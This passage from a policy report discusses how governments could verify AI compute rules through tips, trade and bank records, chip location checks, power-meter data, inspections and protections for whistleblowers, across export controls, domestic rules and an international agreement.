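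### A tip followed by a test

Tips and measurements also reinforce each other when investigators use them in sequence. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 sites, 1 percent are breaking a rule. Informants name 30 percent of the guilty sites and 1 percent of the innocent ones. Inspectors then apply a test that detects 90 percent of guilty sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent ones.

| Stage | Guilty sites | Innocent sites | Share guilty |
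|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Named in a tip | 30 | 99 | 23% |
| Named, and positive on the test | 27 | 5 | About 85% |

The 90 percent figure has a precedent in IAEA safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that they aim for this detection rate when a state diverts a significant amount of nuclear material.

A guilty site is 30 times as likely as an innocent one to attract a tip and 18 times as likely to fail the test, so a tip and a failed test together multiply the odds of guilt by 540. Without tips, inspectors would have to test all 10,000 sites, and only 90 of the 585 positive results, or 15 percent, would be correct. However, they would find 90 guilty sites, compared with 27 if they tested only the reported sites. A regulator that only follows up tips will miss most violators, so it also needs some way of checking sites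 that nobody has reported.

Multiplying the odds is valid only if errors in the tip are unrelated to errors in the test. A lawful military computer center might look suspicious to a neighbor and also trip a power sensor. If half of the wrongly named sites tested positive, the share of guilty sites among the positives would drop from 85 to 35 percent.

A 23 percent chance of guilt is a good reason to visit a site, but not to punish its owner or publish its name, since about three-quarters of the named sites are innocent. Even 85 percent falls short of what a criminal court requires.

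### Export controls

For export controls, the quickest gains would come from paid tips, trade and bank records, and more end-use checks. These need people and legal authority but no new technology, and they also work for chips that companies have already sold. Location verification would follow as exporters ship chips that support it.

On the first day, BIS needs a channel for tips, staff to read them and the power to pay for good ones. It has a hotline and some staff but no power to pay. Even if Congress passes the whistleblower bill, rewards would take time to start. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* estimates that it might take one or two years to collect enough in fines to staff and launch the program. The paper also argues that the program would help even if BIS already has more leads than it can pursue, because insiders would supply evidence and context that should reduce the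 work each lead takes, and the bill would let BIS spend some of the fines on investigations.

Rewards could pay for technical work as well as inside knowledge, because the bill covers a person's own analysis. IAPS notes that TSMC may face a $1 billion fine over the chips that reached Huawei, and that a reward in that case could have reached $300 million. A laboratory made the discovery, so a reward of that size might persuade other laboratories to take suspicious products apart.

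Under the Senate text, awards come only from BIS's own fines, so an informant could lose the reward if a case moves to the FBI, as some chip cases did, according to CBS News. Kean's version is better on this point because it would let BIS pay awards from other agencies' penalties.

Trade and bank records matter most for remote rental, where a breach depends on who the customer is and what the exporter knew. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that BIS keep track of sales of American chips, which would give analysts a list to compare with those records.

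Even after the latest increase, the budget for this work is only about $235 million, which must cover every controlled product as well as chips. Each officer abroad has been making roughly 90 end-use checks a year, so another dozen officers could double the total, provided that host governments let them work. Random or very short-notice visits, which Rehman urges, would add little cost and make it harder to stage a display like the one prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case.

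If the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Department could also accept company attestations in place of inspections or location signals, according to Newsroom America. Attestations are the weakest of these because a company vouches for its own sales, and at Super Micro the executives were allegedly part of the scheme. Location signals combined with random audits would be much harder to defeat.

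### Domestic rules

A government can require the owners of large data centers on its territory to report them. These reports come first in a domestic mix because they create the list that auditors, employees and power analysts can check. The government therefore needs a law from the start that sets a clear size limit, requires owners to report, lets officials audit them, and protects employees who report a breach outside the company.

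*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests a cheap way to make false reports riskier. A company would regularly submit statements from several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, that no forbidden work was going on. To hide a violation, several people would have to sign false statements, and any of them could later become a witness. The paper proposes this for research bans, but it would also suit data center declarations.

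Officials could place full-time auditors at the largest sites and make occasional visits to smaller ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who works in a building every day gets to know its staff, which also gives worried employees someone to talk to.

Most of the equipment for a power search already exists. According to Parshall, about 85 percent of American commercial meters are smart meters that record use every hour or every 15 minutes, and the lines that supply local areas generally have monitors too. The government would mainly need legal authority to use the data and staff to follow up on it. Finding a secret run of 10^26 operations might take 10,000 visits a year. At the pace of OSHA's federal inspectors, who number somewhat fewer than 1,000, that would require roughly 300 inspectors.

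Power data can also help at declared sites. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues, who found that the rhythm of a facility's power use can show whether it is training a model or running a finished one. This would catch a careless operator more easily than one who disguises the rhythm. Parshall also suggests comparing the power a declared site draws from the grid with readings from meters inside it, which could limit how much undeclared compute its owner can hide there.

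Employees remain the best source on who is renting the chips and what model the renters are training. Their reports are more useful for enforcing a domestic rule than an export control, because the employees, the employer and the courts are all in one country. The main danger is that the government will tolerate breaches by a company it favors, so employees need more than one office to report to.

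### An international agreement

An agreement between rivals should start with the chips that each side can count. Governments would declare their chips and data centers, inspectors would check them, and factories would report new production. National intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find undeclared chips and data centers, and inspectors would have the right to visit a site based on a lead.

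Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight existing proposals and concluded that they give more attention to controlling monitored sites than to finding hidden ones. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include short-notice challenge inspections, but only five protect whistleblowers and four use human intelligence or interviews.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data center computations, so inspectors would have to start work before the best instruments exist. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, the operator could switch it off. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this option stays reliable because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point.

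Continuous access would require a large staff, since keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people. If all of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts needed it, the agreement would require about 1,700 to 6,600 inspectors. Many of these sites do no AI work, so the real number could be lower. The IAEA covers about 1,300 facilities with roughly 300 inspectors, and its safeguards work cost roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s. It needs so few inspectors because they mostly visit rather than stay, and rely on seals and cameras between visits.

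The right to inspect on a lead needs careful design. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. But no member has used this right in almost 30 years, perhaps because a mistaken public accusation would hurt the accuser. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests international search warrants instead, approved by a judge the host country has accepted. A judge could authorize a visit without one government having to accuse another in public.

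Such a visit may come too late to stop a banned training run at a large cluster. Under the chemical treaty, a host can keep inspectors out for up to 108 hours after they arrive. In that time, 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete almost four training runs of the size that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban, while 1,000 would be less than halfway through one. Monitoring therefore has to be in place at large clusters before anyone uses them, but informants and inspectors have time to stop work at small ones.

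Governments would also have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept, a question science cannot settle. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The talks failed, and the treaty the two sides signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that both numbers were political judgments. He recommends that countries test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden, as an international group of seismologists did over two decades for the later test ban.

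### What each part prevents

A government or treaty body that has to build one of these systems in stages should know what it gives up by leaving a part out.

| Rule | Missing part | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Paid tips | Schemes with convincing paperwork may produce no lead |
| Export controls | Trade and bank records | Investigators cannot show who bought the chips or what the seller knew |
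| Export controls | End-use checks | Nobody tests whether a suspicious buyer really has the servers |
| Export controls | Location verification | A diverted chip goes unnoticed until a person or document reveals it |
| Domestic rule | Company reporting | There is no list, and no offense of staying off it |
| Domestic rule | Audits | False declarations stand |
| Domestic rule | Protected staff reports | Forbidden work at a declared site is easier to hide |
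| Domestic rule | Power data | Small sites with loyal staff stay hidden |
| International agreement | Chip accounting | Hidden sites can keep growing after the agreement starts |
| International agreement | Inspections | Each government has to trust its rival's declarations |
| International agreement | Intelligence and whistleblowers | Sites that a government never declared produce few leads |
| International agreement | Right to inspect on a lead | Suspicions build up and nobody can confirm them |

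### The case for relying on hardware

Some researchers think that checks on chips could handle most of the verification and leave little for informants. Harack and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. Governments can use spies and satellites to learn roughly how much computing infrastructure a rival has, but not reliably what it computes. The chips can provide that information if both sides trust the devices that monitor them. Their plan mainly combines special-purpose verification hardware in data centers with a separate data center that both sides have inspected and can use to check each other's work without seeing it. They designed it to work even if developers can train models across many small sites and governments use AI for secret military work.

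There are other reasons to prefer hardware. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. They also suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign customers use its chips, it might replace some bans on sales to whole countries and let American companies sell more. Informants may become scarcer as AI systems take over research.

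The argument is convincing for declared sites, but it depends on equipment that does not yet exist at scale and that would do nothing about chips outside the system.

Daley warns that data proving compliance can also reveal how fast a country can bring computing power into use, when its laboratories run experiments and where its equipment fails. AI makes it easier to extract such secrets from harmless-looking records, so better monitoring can make governments less willing to share data. With less data, the other side has more doubts and demands more access, which makes the first side more worried about spying. Daley's partial remedy is to let the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state.

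### The case for relying on intelligence

The opposing view is that verification will always depend on intelligence, because instruments work only where someone has installed them. Nuclear history strongly supports this view, since inspectors looking for secret sites have relied on tips from governments.

Governments would also keep spying under any treaty. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's cooperation. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed this kind of monitoring, and Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar instruments. An AI agreement could include the same promise with few drawbacks, and a government that broke it would give its rivals a reason to investigate.

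But human sources have weaknesses too. The CIA journal article *Espionage in Our AI Future* predicts that AI will make them more important, but warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where officers will meet their agents. An agent would also struggle to prove that a model stayed within a legal limit, and a rival government has no reason to trust an American agent's reports. American intelligence about Iraq in 2002 failed to convince even many of Washington's allies. If an agreement relied only on intelligence, each side could accuse the other, and they would have no shared way to settle the dispute.

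The disagreement is largely about how much illicit compute will sit outside the monitored system. At first the share could be large, since many existing chips have no known location, and the search would have to rely mostly on people and documents. As old chips wear out and factories register new ones, the search could rely more on hardware. The opposite could happen if AI developers learn to train dangerous models on a handful of old chips. Nobody knows which trend will be faster, so it would be risky to close informant channels once the monitoring hardware is working.

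### Who should receive a lead

BIS is the natural recipient of tips about export control violations, but the allegations about stalled inquiries show the danger of relying on one agency. A law could require that the Justice Department receive a copy of every serious tip, or that it automatically receive any tip BIS has not assessed within the 60 days the Senate bill allows. Automatic transfer is better than leaving staff to approach the FBI on their own, which depends on their courage and contacts.

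Congress can be another outlet, although a slow one, and the chips may have moved by the time lawmakers hold a hearing. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power to demand information about the administration's enforcement of AI chip controls, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). In November the Republican chairs of three House committees asked Nvidia's chief executive to a closed briefing, according to Public Trust Tracker. Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge* (2026) reports that after the CBS report, Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, suggested that the House Judiciary Committee start looking in January at whether anyone at Commerce had committed "high crimes". Lawmakers can expose a stalled case and force officials to explain it, but they cannot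 charge a smuggler or seize a server.

In an international agreement, Daley would give the job to a technical secretariat that both governments run. It would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for access when the evidence suggested a breach. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences. The secretariat should not need the accused country's permission to act. Scher and colleagues would put a council led by the United States and China in charge of the agreement, and if both had to approve every inspection, each could block inspections of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting an inspection proceed unless a large majority objects.

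### Protecting the person behind a lead

Whoever receives a tip should keep the informant's identity separate from the information. One small office can hold the name, assess how the person came to know the information, and pass on only the address or serial number to investigators. A national intelligence agency can do the same when it gives a lead to international inspectors, who can't leak a name they never received.

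An inspection can also give a source away. If inspectors rarely visit and suddenly arrive at one warehouse, its owner will ask who talked. Inspectors could avoid this by mixing visits prompted by tips with random checks. Suppose they visit 20 sites in a month, 19 chosen at random and one because of a tip. If they follow the same routine everywhere, the owner of the reported site cannot tell that a tip prompted the visit. The regime needs random checks anyway to find violators whom nobody reports.

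An independent reason for the visit protects the informant even better. Inspectors could cite a missed location signal or an odd power reading, as the IAEA could point to its own samples when North Korea complained about American intelligence. The reason has to be true. Investigators may still have to tell a court about the tip later, and a government should warn informants of that before they give their names.

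Finally, agencies should record where each lead came from, what confirmed it and what happened next, and publish the totals without identifying anyone. BIS does not do this now. After a few years, the totals would show which of paid tips, bank records and location checks were producing cases that held up, and officials could assign staff and money accordingly.
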